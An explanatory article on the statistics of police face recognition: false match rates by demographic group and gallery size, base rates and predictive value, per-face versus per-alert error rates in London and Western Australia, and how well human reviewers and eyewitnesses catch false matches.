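The binomial model treats everyone in the gallery as an equally likely false match, but a young man from Ghana is much more likely to match another young man from Ghana than an old woman from Poland. A more exact version uses a separate FMR for each pair of demographic groups. To find the FPIR for a probe from one group, it multiplies the number of people enrolled from each group by the rate at which the two groups match each other, and adds up the results. (This sum replaces N × FMR, and like it holds only while the total is small.)

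The model therefore depends on how many people of similar age, sex and origin are enrolled, and on how often the software confuses them with one another. If false matches occurred only within a sex, doubling the number of men enrolled would double the FPIR for men and leave it unchanged for women. In reality, some false matches occur between groups. For example, NIST found significant false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20. The calculation would be simpler for fingerprints and irises, where specialists generally believe that false match rates do not depend on these groups.

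Grother's chart for one Innovatrics algorithm shows how much false match rates can vary by country of birth among men aged 20 to 35. At a single threshold, photos of two different men born in Poland matched in about one comparison in 24,000. The rate was about one in 3,700 for Kenya, one in 2,600 for Mexico, one in 1,600 for Vietnam and one in 1,550 for Ghana. False matches were also fairly common between men from different countries in the same region. For example, the rate between Ghana and Nigeria was about one in 2,400. The rate between Ghana and Poland was one in a million or less.

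We can put these rates into the model for an imaginary gallery of 1,000 young men. Grother's chart uses a threshold that is too lax for a large search, so the differences between the values in the table are more informative than the values themselves.

| Gallery | FPIR when searching for a Polish man | FPIR when searching for a Ghanaian man |
|---|---|---|
| 900 Polish, 100 Ghanaian | 3.7% | 6.3% |
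| 500 Polish, 500 Ghanaian | 2.1% | 28% |
| 100 Polish, 900 Ghanaian | 0.5% | 44% |

In the first row, Ghanaians make up only a tenth of the gallery, but a Ghanaian who is not in it is still more likely to produce a false match than a Pole is. In the last row, the difference is almost a hundredfold, with the same software, threshold and number of photos.

Drozdowski and colleagues found that the mix of people in a gallery can reverse which group is at a disadvantage. In the mugshots they used, ArcFace falsely matched two women almost four times as often as two men, and rarely matched a woman with a man. So women had the higher FPIR in a balanced gallery, but men did when 90% of the people enrolled were men. The model overestimated the rates but very closely predicted the ratio between women's and men's rates.

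Even if a vendor shows that error rates for single comparisons are equal across groups, a police search may still treat those groups unequally. A mugshot database holds the most photos of the groups that police arrest most often, so innocent members of those groups have the most potential lookalikes in it. NIST's model also predicts that if detectives submit twice as many probe photos from one group, that group will get twice as many false matches, even at the same false positive identification rate (FPIR).

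Demographic differences persist in one-to-many searches. Grother presents results for dozens of algorithms with a threshold meant to give an FPIR of 0.2%, or one in 500. In the example he highlights, one in 16 searches for an East Asian woman falsely returned another East Asian woman, compared with about one in 1,300 for East European men. The rate for East Asian women depended heavily on the algorithm, ranging from under 0.1% with the best on the chart to about 40% with the worst.

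### What a trial on a small gallery suggests

A police department might try out a product on photos of 1,000 local people before connecting it to a state database. At a false match rate of one in a million, it could run 100 searches for people who are not in the gallery and have a 90% chance of seeing no false matches. The officers would reasonably conclude that the software returns nothing when the person isn't in the gallery. With the same threshold and a gallery of a million, about 63 of those 100 searches would return at least one stranger, unless the product adjusts its scores for gallery size.

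If the officers search without a threshold, they will see many wrong faces in the trial, most of them easy to reject. They may conclude that the software's mistakes are obvious and that a strong resemblance means a correct match. Similarity scores can mislead them in the same way. In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, a score of 0.4 would have been exceptional for a stranger in the gallery of 500 images, but it was the average for the highest-scoring stranger among 24,000. Volunteers who saw these strangers in photo lineups also picked the ones from the largest gallery more often. Michigan's police have searched a much larger database, of about 49 million photos.

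The trial gallery may also contain very few people from some groups. Officers who test the software with a probe photo of someone from such a group will get a poor lookalike or, if the software applies a similarity threshold, no match. With the same photo, they could get a close lookalike from a state database that holds tens of thousands of people of the same age, sex and origin.

Police still have a good reason to use the larger database, because it is more likely to include the offender. The software may also succeed as often as it did in the trial. If it found nearly everyone whose good photo was in the small database, NIST's figures suggest that a leading algorithm will find nearly everyone with a good photo in the large one too. Officers who see it succeed as often as before have little reason to suspect that its wrong answers have become harder to recognize.

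## How often a match is the right person

A larger gallery contains more strangers who could be mistaken for the suspect. The chance that a match is correct also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the person sought is in the gallery.

Suppose a program has a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 10%, so it finds nine out of ten people who are in the gallery. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 5%, so one in 20 searches for someone who is not in the gallery returns a stranger. The table shows the results of 1,000 searches at three base rates.

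| Searches in which the culprit is in the gallery | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 99% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

At a base rate of 20%, the culprit is in the gallery in 200 of the 1,000 searches, and the software finds him in 180 of them. In the other 800 searches it wrongly matches a stranger 40 times, so 180 of the 220 matches are right. At a base rate of 2%, the software is equally accurate, but the culprit is in the gallery in only 20 searches, which leaves 980 that could return a false match.

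The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the base rate, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of matches that are right, is

PPV = p × (1 − FNIR) / [p × (1 − FNIR) + (1 − p) × FPIR]

This version assumes that a search returns nobody when it misses the culprit. Some of these searches return a stranger instead, so the true value is slightly lower.

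The software reports a match in 90% of searches when the culprit is in the gallery and in 5% when he is not, so a match multiplies the odds that he is there by 18. At a base rate of 20%, a match raises the odds from 1:4 to 18:4, which is a probability of 82%. At a base rate of 2%, it raises them from 1:49 to 18:49, or 27%. With this software, most matches are wrong once the base rate falls below about 5%.

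A detective working at the 80% base rate would see one wrong match in 73 and might call the software almost infallible. A colleague working at 2% would see nearly three wrong matches for every right one. Both could describe their cases accurately and still disagree about how reliable the software is.

### Searches that always return a face

Detectives mostly search without a threshold, so they get a top candidate every time. Suppose again that the culprit is in the gallery in 20% of searches, and that the software ranks him first in 90% of those. In 1,000 searches, the top candidate is the culprit 180 times, or 18%. In the other 820, the top candidate is a stranger, because a stranger outranks the culprit in 20 searches and the culprit is not in the gallery in 800. The system with a threshold also found 180 culprits, but it returned only 40 strangers.

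The top candidate is the culprit in 18% of searches. Better software could raise that to 20% at most, because the culprit is in the gallery in only 20% of searches. If the culprit were in the gallery in 40% of searches, and the software still ranked nine out of ten of those culprits first, the top candidate would be right 36% of the time.

James Craig estimated that Detroit's software, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time. That would be true if the software ranked 90% of enrolled culprits first but only about 4% of culprits were enrolled. It would also be true if 20% were enrolled but the photos were so poor that the software ranked only one in five of them first. Detroit would need a different remedy in each case, and we can't tell from the 96% alone which case applied.

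### How often the culprit is in the gallery

Police forces rarely record how often a match is the right person, and published figures are hard to find. A detective whose search fails usually cannot tell whether the software missed the culprit or his photo was not in the gallery it searched. To find out, the force would have to solve the case by other means and then check whether his photo was in the gallery on the day of the search. Even then, it would learn only about solved cases, which may involve more people already known to the police than unsolved cases do.

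Confirmed identifications would set a minimum for how often the person sought is in the gallery. If 15% of a force's searches led to the right person, he was in the gallery for at least 15% of them. But to calculate that percentage, the force would have to record the outcome of every search, including the abandoned ones.

The kind of photos in a gallery gives a rough idea of who is missing from it. A custody database leaves out anyone the police have never arrested, and it may leave out some people they have arrested. When the Metropolitan Police launched its current system for searching images after a crime, the system had access to only some of the force's custody photos. A gallery of driver's license photos or internet pictures covers far more people, which raises the base rate, but it also contains closer lookalikes.

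The base rate also depends on which cases detectives choose to run searches for. A unit that investigates repeat burglars should find a larger share of its suspects in a custody database than one that deals with fraud by foreign visitors. A force's matches could therefore become less reliable after it extends searches to new kinds of crime, even if its software and gallery stay the same.

### Why a score of 93 percent is not a 93% chance

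Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that police in Florida arrested the wrong man, Robert Dillon, after a search returned his face with a "93 percent similarity score." The score measures how similar two faces are and does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the video. A developer can rescale any score to run from 0 to 100, so the percent sign does not make it a probability.

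A face recognition product gives the same two photos the same score whether the gallery holds 500 people or 50 million, unless it adjusts scores for gallery size. The score also stays the same whether the culprit is usually in the gallery or almost never is. But the probability that the match is right depends on both the size of the gallery and how often the culprit is in it.

Suppose a match requires a score that one pair of strangers in a million would reach and that the right person reaches 90% of the time. If the gallery holds 1,000 people and includes the culprit in 20% of searches, more than 99% of matches are right. In a gallery of a million, NIST's binomial model gives a 63% chance that a search for an absent person returns at least one stranger with such a score. At most about 26% of matches would then be right if the gallery again included the culprit in 20% of searches, and at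 most 59% if it included the culprit in half of them.

A detective who hears that only one stranger in a million would score as high as the suspect did may conclude that the match has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that a stranger would match with the chance that a person who matches is a stranger.

Reading scores as probabilities can also make good matches look doubtful. London's street cameras raise an alert at a score of 0.64, which could be misread as a 64% chance that the match is right. But the entries in the Metropolitan Police's log for 2026, up to 7 September, add up to only 13 false alerts among about 2,435. If the scores were probabilities, so few errors would mean that the average alert had scored above 0.99.

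### Cameras in a crowd

A street camera in effect runs a search for every passer-by, and almost all of these searches are non-mated. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, ten of them wanted. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and raises a false alert for one in 10,000 of the others. Officers receive nine correct alerts and about ten false ones, and the system misses one wanted person. Only 47% of the alerts are right, even though the system handled 99.99% of passers-by correctly.

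The share of alerts that are right depends on how many people in the crowd are wanted. If 100 of the 100,000 were wanted, about 90% of the alerts would be right, compared with about 8% if only one were.

For police in England and Wales, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) defines the false alert rate as the number of people the system wrongly flags divided by the number who pass the camera. It advises that this rate should be 0.1% or less in most settings. In the crowd with ten wanted people, a system at that limit would produce 100 false alerts and nine correct ones, so it would comply with the guidance even though 92% of its alerts were wrong.

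### London's trials

London's Metropolitan Police tested face recognition with street cameras ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six tests, from the control room and on the street, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The system raised 42 alerts that they could analyze. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them, mostly in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

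Newspapers and websites reported that the system was 81% inaccurate, because only eight of its 42 alerts were right. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. When the force began regular use, its senior technologist, Johanna Morley, gave its own figure of one false alert per 1,000 faces, or 0.1%. The news site DIGIT printed both figures in the same article as if they were competing estimates of one quantity. They could both be true, because the first is a percentage of alerts and the second is a percentage of faces scanned.

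The claim that 81% of alerts were inaccurate counts every unchecked alert as an error. Fussey and Murray warn in a footnote that the eight correct alerts were only the ones that officers could verify. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the four who got away, so anywhere from eight (19%) to 28 (67%) of the alerts could have been correct. The true figure was probably near the lower end, because officers had looked at the 16 dismissed alerts and thought the matches were wrong.

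The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) counted all the force's alerts since 2016 and found that 150 of about 175 were false. It accused the police of choosing a metric that made the technology look much more accurate than it was. In the group's best example, an operation at Oxford Circus in February 2020, cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. The false alerts were 0.08% of the faces scanned but 87.5% of the alerts.

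But its total was already out of date in 2023. Ninety-five of the 150 false alerts came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the force was using an earlier and apparently weaker algorithm. The group's own table shows that operations from January 2022 to May 2023 produced 16 alerts that the police recorded as correct and three false ones. Anyone who still judged the system by the Carnival would have badly underestimated its accuracy in 2023.

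### London and Western Australia now

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarizes the force's latest annual report, which covers September 2024 to September 2025. The report's false alert rate of 0.0003% is based on ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly matched, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The summary reports 962 arrests but does not give the total number of alerts.

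*LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 2,077 alerts in 203 operations. By the force's classification, 2,067 of them were correct, or 99.5%. The number of arrests would be a poor measure of correct matches, because watchlists also include people, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop just to check that they are obeying a court order.

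The police count some alerts as correct without checking the person's identity. Big Brother Watch says its observers saw people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that the police sometimes recorded these alerts as true. The 2026 log lists roughly 40 unconfirmed true alerts up to early September. Even if all of them were wrong, about 98% of the alerts in that period would still have been correct, so this system is very different from the one Fussey and Murray watched.

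Both parts of the calculation have changed since Oxford Circus. False alerts fell from about one face in 1,200 to one in 300,000 or more, while correct alerts rose from one face in 8,600 to roughly one in 1,500. Longer watchlists are one likely reason for the rise. In the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, the lists never exceeded 2,401 people, but by summer 2026 they contained about 18,000. The drop in false alerts did most of the work. With that change alone, about 97% of alerts would now be right, whereas the rise in correct alerts alone would have left more than half of them wrong. (The starting point is a single operation, so these figures are rough.)

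The BBC reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the annual report were black. The police called the sample very small and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Eight out of ten would be less surprising if most of the cameras were in areas with many black residents, so a fair comparison requires the number of faces scanned from each group.

Western Australia ran a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. It puts the error at 0.00065% and says this reflects "a high level of system accuracy." It does not give the number of correct alerts, but subtracting the incorrect ones leaves 283, or 97% of the total. The force lists 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, and ten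 people identified for welfare reasons, which would account for 278 of the 283 if nobody appears twice.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Errors per face | Errors per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

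Western Australia's error rate per face was about twice London's, but its error rate per alert was about six times as high. The extra factor of three comes from Western Australia's cameras raising fewer correct alerts per face, about one for every 4,900. Its watchlist may have contained fewer of the people passing by, or the cameras may have missed more of them.

The Perth Royal Show, a fair in the same trial, had an even lower rate of alerts, with 15 for 223,749 faces. At the trial's average false alert rate, one or two of those alerts would have been wrong. An officer at the fair should therefore have trusted an alert somewhat less than an officer elsewhere in the trial, even though the chance of wrongly flagging any one visitor was the same.

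A perfect record over a small number of alerts can't rule out occasional errors. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A system that was wrong in 5% of its alerts would still have about a one in 23 chance of getting 61 in a row right.

### The case for counting faces

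The police have good reason to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. The resulting false alert rate is the chance that the camera will wrongly flag an ordinary passer-by, which is what he is most likely to ask about. In London that chance is now about one in 300,000 each time he walks past.

The false alert rate also helps commanders plan. The College of Policing notes that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people the system processes, and wants commanders to set a threshold that keeps false alerts manageable. A commander who expects 50,000 people can multiply that figure by the rate to estimate the number of false alerts, then work out how many officers to send.

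Errors per alert are too unstable for this purpose, because they change with the number of wanted people who happen to pass. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August 2026, one of six alerts (17%) was false, although nothing suggests that the software was worse there than elsewhere. In Leytonstone two days later, the cameras raised no alerts, so there was no rate to calculate. Errors per face depend more on the system itself, although they also vary with the threshold and the length of the watchlist.

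The police also argue that a false alert does little harm when an officer checks it. The Metropolitan Police says that no false alert led to an arrest in the year its report covers. Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, says in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) that officers spoke to all nine people the system had wrongly flagged and arrested none of them.

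These are good reasons to publish errors per face, but not to publish only that figure. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are right, and so does anyone deciding whether the stops are justified. Police already have the counts needed to calculate this. London's log lists total and false alerts for every operation, but the only error percentage it includes is per face.

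In the British Transport Police's station trial, the error rate per face fell from about 0.0003% in June to 0.0002% by late September 2026 simply because more people walked past. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by then the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The 0.0002% rate was lower than London's or Western Australia's.

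Neither denominator shows how many wanted people walk past without an alert. The College of Policing says a force can measure its detection rate only by putting people such as its own staff on a special watchlist and sending them past the cameras. A force that raises its threshold will usually improve both published error rates, but without such a test nobody will know how many more wanted people it misses.

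## What human reviewers and witnesses catch

A common answer to worries about false matches is that the software only suggests a face and a person always checks it. According to *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology in criminal justice systems* (2021), British law at the time also required this, because the Data Protection Act 2018 said a human had to check any identification decision that an algorithm made.

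Police may check a match twice. First, a reviewer compares the probe with the candidates. If the reviewer approves one, a witness may then see that person's photo in a lineup. Researchers have tested people at both steps, using photos for which the correct answer was known.

To judge a check, we need to know how often people accept the wrong person and how often they accept the right one. The first rate is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejected every candidate would catch every false match but also rule out every culprit.

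### Comparing photos of strangers

Most people can recognize a friend in almost any photo but are much worse at deciding whether two photos show the same stranger. On standard tests, they get about 70% to 80% of pairs right, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024).

Checking faces every day at work does not seem to make people much better at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else, and students did about as badly. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy had nothing to do with how long they had worked or trained.

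The next test, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), used the output of a real face search. The researchers searched more than a million Australian passport photos for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. In half of these lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that he was absent.

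Passport staff who used the same software at work, checking about 60 lists a day, were right 48% of the time, the same as people with no training. The applicant was missing from half the lists, so someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50% without accusing any innocent applicants, but would have missed every fraudulent one.

Seven specialist examiners, who compared faces in suspected fraud cases, did much better, with 69% of their answers correct. They missed the applicant about as often as the others but wrongly picked strangers less often. Scores among the passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85% and again had no relation to years of service. White and colleagues therefore recommended choosing staff by testing them.

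In most of these lists, the photos of the same person were taken years apart, which makes them harder to match. But the age gap cannot explain why people also did badly when the list contained no photo of the applicant. White and colleagues suspected that the software had made the task harder by drawing strangers' faces from a huge database, whereas earlier experimenters had picked similar faces by hand from small collections.

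That software predates deep neural networks. Argueta and colleagues summarize a 2024 study in which a team led by Eden Clothier compared lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer software, examiners were less likely to pick the right person when he was on the list and less likely to reject the list when he wasn't, because the strangers on it were easier to confuse with him. A newer algorithm may still find more culprits overall, because it is more likely to put the right person on the list.

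Longer lists also cause errors. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks than shorter ones, among experienced reviewers as well as novices. Reviewers tended to make their correct decisions quickly, and started to guess if they didn't find the person soon. A detective who asks for a long list to avoid missing anyone may therefore miss more people. Argueta and colleagues mention a Michigan search that returned 243 candidates.

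The best human results come from specialists with time to work. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) describes a difficult test on which students got over 30% of answers wrong on average, and professional groups under 10%. Nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score. An assurance that a person checks every match therefore means little unless we know who that person is.

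### False matches from current software

In most older experiments, researchers either chose the pairs of faces themselves or used outdated software. The best evidence on the errors of current products comes from a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photos of about 2,100 people and collected pairs of strangers to whom the algorithms gave high similarity scores.

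They sorted these false matches into three levels of strictness. At the laxest level, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers would score at least as high as the falsely matched pair. The range was one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 at the middle level, and one in 100,000 to one in a million at the strictest.

The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs from one of the algorithms, with three false matches from each level and three pairs that showed the same person. They had no time limit and did not know the algorithm's result. They answered on a seven-point scale of certainty, and the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

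Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the most lenient level, slightly more at the middle level, and 21% at the strictest. They recognized only 67% of the true pairs, even though these scored higher than any of the false matches.

Even untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches, which Edakoth and colleagues reasonably see as support for human review. But the same people also rejected a third of the correct matches, so a police force that relied on them would lose many culprits its software had found.

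The three levels correspond roughly to databases of different sizes, because the closest lookalike in a database of N people has a score that about one stranger in N would reach. The laxest level is therefore typical of lookalikes from databases of 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the strictest is typical of those from databases of 100,000 to a million. Many police searches use even larger databases, which contain rarer lookalikes. The team had photos of only 2,100 people, too few to find enough of these lookalikes to test, but it expected reviewers to do worse on them.

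### Why the remaining errors are harder to see

Raising the threshold removes the false matches that the algorithm scores lowest. People and software agree to some extent about which faces are alike, so the false matches that remain also look more alike to the reviewer than the ones removed, and are harder to catch.

Suppose a program makes a million comparisons between strangers. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it reports 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who err as often as these volunteers would accept about 90 of them. At a rate of one in 100,000, it reports ten, and they would accept about two. Better software or a stricter threshold therefore still lets far fewer errors through, but reviewers miss more than twice the share of those that remain. A reviewer who caught nearly all of an old system's errors will catch a smaller share of a more accurate one's.

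Errors also become harder to notice when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger in which people overlooked about 25% of mismatched pairs of faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. In London, only about one street camera alert in 200 is false, so officers have little practice in rejecting one. Reviewers of investigative lists may instead get used to saying no, because nearly every face they see belongs to the wrong person.

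At the strictest level, reviewers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from the worst of the four algorithms as from the best, although all four were about equally accurate by the usual measures. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should also test how well people can catch a product's errors. This is sensible, but the evidence is thin because each algorithm supplied only three false matches per level, so one pair of unusually similar strangers could account for much of the difference. The whole study also used only six different true pairs, which makes the 67% less certain than it would seem from the number of volunteers.

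This task differed from police work. All the photos were sharp, well lit and taken from the front. Reviewers judged one pair at a time instead of choosing from a list, and nobody told them the software's result. These conditions probably made them more accurate than they would be with a frame from a security camera.

The team also deliberately used the highest-scoring false matches at each level and the lowest-scoring true pairs above the strictest level, which made the task harder. Nine of every 12 pairs were false, which may have encouraged people to answer "different." Trained examiners would probably have done better. The rates are therefore a rough guide to what untrained people can do with good photos, and no police force should take them as its own error rates.

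### When reviewers see the software's verdict

In practice, reviewers often know what the software has concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect on 343 volunteers, who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people," which they believed was a computer's or another person's decision. In fact, the researchers showed each pair with one label to half of these volunteers and with the other label to the rest.

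| Label | False pairs accepted | True pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well with the labels as without them, but the labels changed how much likeness the volunteers required before they answered "same." The effect was the same whether the label was said to come from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people than said they distrusted computers.

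A difference of eight percentage points is modest, and it shows that people do not simply copy the label. But the effect is larger when they are unsure, as they are likely to be when a pair is hard. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people first judged each pair alone, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change their own. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had felt certain.

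These participants knew from the start that the system was right 92.3% of the time. With its help, their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, still well below what they would have scored by always accepting its answers. They rejected many of its correct answers and failed to correct many of its mistakes. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, had found the same pattern even when the system erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. So reviewers may miss errors they would have noticed if they had seen the photos before the system's answer.

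People rely more on face recognition software when faces are covered. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) showed this with surgical masks in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions*, and the same presumably applies to a robber with a scarf over his mouth.

One remedy is to show reviewers the similarity score. Mueller and colleagues gave people in London 160 pairs of faces, 10% of which showed different people, along with the verdicts of a system that got every pair right. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" answered "match" more readily and gained confidence even on pairs whose scores were close to the system's threshold for a match. People who saw the score were more cautious about those pairs. Both groups were equally accurate overall, and nobody in either got every pair right. A score can help if reviewers know where the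 threshold is and do not mistake the score for a probability.

Investigative searches have no threshold and don't declare a match, but the order of the list still gives the reviewer a hint, because he knows the software ranked the top face as the most similar. Some face would be at the top even if the culprit were not in the database.

### Witnesses and the lookalike

After a reviewer approves a candidate, police may put his photo in a lineup, as they did in several of the known wrongful arrests. A lineup is supposed to test the suspicion against the memory of someone who saw the culprit. In the usual American lineup, the witness sees the suspect's photo and five fillers, which are photos of people the police know to be innocent.

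A lineup works only if an innocent suspect does not look much more like the culprit than the fillers do. A face search undermines this because it picks the suspect for looking like the culprit, and larger databases produce closer lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting lookalikes from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots into lineups.

The witnesses were 104 people from the University of Notre Dame, who studied photos of a "culprit" rather than watching a crime. Each held one photo of him and sorted eight others into two piles, four of him and four of other men. They could not go on until the piles were correct, which took between one and five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six lineup photos one at a time and answered yes or no to each. They could change their choice later in the lineup but could not go back to an earlier photo.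 Everyone did this for six culprits, following instructions adapted from those that police and prosecutors use in Portland, Oregon.

Some lineups contained a different photo of the culprit, and the others contained one of the three lookalikes instead. Each culprit's lineups always used the same five fillers, who came from further down the list of similar faces (21st to 25th place in the middle gallery).

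| Suspect in the lineup | Witness picked the suspect | Witness picked a filler | Witness picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 photos | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photos | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photos | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Witnesses picked the innocent man more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery. The difference from each smaller gallery was statistically significant, and the smaller galleries gave almost identical results.

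Comparing the lookalike with the fillers shows how fair each lineup was. With the gallery of 500, witnesses picked each filler 6.4% of the time on average and the lookalike 8.2% of the time, so he faced only slightly more risk than any other innocent man in the lineup. With the largest gallery, they picked each filler 8.5% of the time on average and the lookalike 20.2% of the time. His photo stood out because of the way the software had found him. Mueller and colleagues had warned of a similar danger when police use software to choose the fillers, since people and algorithms differ in which faces they rate as similar.

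Police know that the fillers in a lineup are innocent, so they usually learn of the mistake when a witness picks one. They get no such warning when the witness picks an innocent lookalike found by the face recognition search, and the choice seems to confirm the search.

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a scale of one to ten, witnesses who picked someone gave an average confidence of 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and the largest was significant. The averages also include witnesses who picked a filler, so they do not show how confident witnesses were about the lookalike. Those who picked a filler outnumbered those who picked the lookalike by about two to one with the largest gallery and about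 four to one with the smaller ones. Witnesses who picked someone from a lineup that included the real culprit were clearly more confident, at 7.5, so confidence was still some indication of whether a choice was right.

The experiment was fairly small. The 20.2% comes from 21 picks in 104 lineups, and the lineups with the largest gallery used only six culprits. Two of the six were not used in the lineups that included the real culprit, and no participant saw both kinds of lineup. The participants had also studied several clear photos of the culprit a minute earlier, which few real witnesses can do. A frightened witness who saw a stranger for a few seconds would probably recognize the culprit less often. It is harder to predict how often that witness would pick a lookalike.

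### How much an approval is worth

We can measure the value of a check by its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which people approve the right person divided by the rate at which they approve the wrong one. Multiplying the odds that a candidate is the culprit by this ratio gives the odds after an approval. If the ratio is one, an approval is worthless, because people approve the wrong person just as often as the right one.

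Neither Argueta's team nor Edakoth's calculates such ratios, but they follow from the published rates.

| Check | Right person approved | Wrong person approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, laxest level | 67% | 8.5% | 7.9 |
| Reviewer, strictest level | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Witness, gallery of 500 | 54.9% | 8.2% | 6.7 |
| Witness, gallery of 24,000 | 54.9% | 20.2% | 2.7 |

A witness's choice is therefore much weaker evidence if the suspect came from the larger gallery, even though the witness is just as honest and the lineup looks the same. The ratio of 2.7 is based on so few picks that chance alone would allow anything from about 1.8 to 4.

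Take the earlier example of 1,000 investigative searches, in which the top candidate was the culprit 180 times (18%) and a stranger 820 times. Suppose a reviewer checks each top candidate and errs as often as the volunteers did at the strictest level. He would approve 121 of the 180 right candidates and 172 of the 820 wrong ones, so an approved candidate would have a 41% chance of being the culprit.

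The check more than doubles the chance that the match is right, and it spares 648 innocent people further suspicion. But most of the candidates who pass it are still innocent, and it wrongly rules out 59 culprits. If false matches were as easy to spot as those at the most lenient level, an approved match would have a 63% chance of being right.

### Checks that fail together

A witness may then pick the approved candidate from a lineup. If the suspect came from a large gallery and the odds can simply be multiplied again, the pick raises them by another factor of 2.7, and the chance that he is the culprit becomes 66%. On the same assumption, a second witness would bring it to 84%.

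This calculation is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong candidate who has fooled the reviewer is no more likely than any other wrong candidate to fool the witness. The checks are unlikely to be independent when the reviewer and the witness both judge by likeness, because the wrong candidates who get past the reviewer are mostly those who look most like the culprit, and a witness will tend to pick the same ones.

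Suppose, for example, that four in five of the wrong candidates look only moderately like the culprit. Reviewers approve 10% of these, and witnesses pick 10%. The rest are close lookalikes, and reviewers approve 65% of them while witnesses pick 60%. Overall, reviewers approve 21% of wrong candidates and witnesses pick 20%, about the same as in the experiments.

| | Right candidates | Wrong candidates, independent checks | Wrong candidates, checks fooled by the same lookalikes |
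|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns | 180 | 820 | 820 |
| Reviewer approves | 121 | 172 | 172 |
| Witness then picks | 66 | 35 | 71 |
| Share right after both checks | | 66% | 48% |

In the last column, the lineup has raised the chance only from 41% to 48%. Anyone who saw that the software, a trained reviewer and an eyewitness had all settled on the same man would probably think the case much stronger than that. (The example assumes that witnesses recognize all the right candidates equally well. If they do better with the ones that reviewers approved, the lineup is worth somewhat more.)

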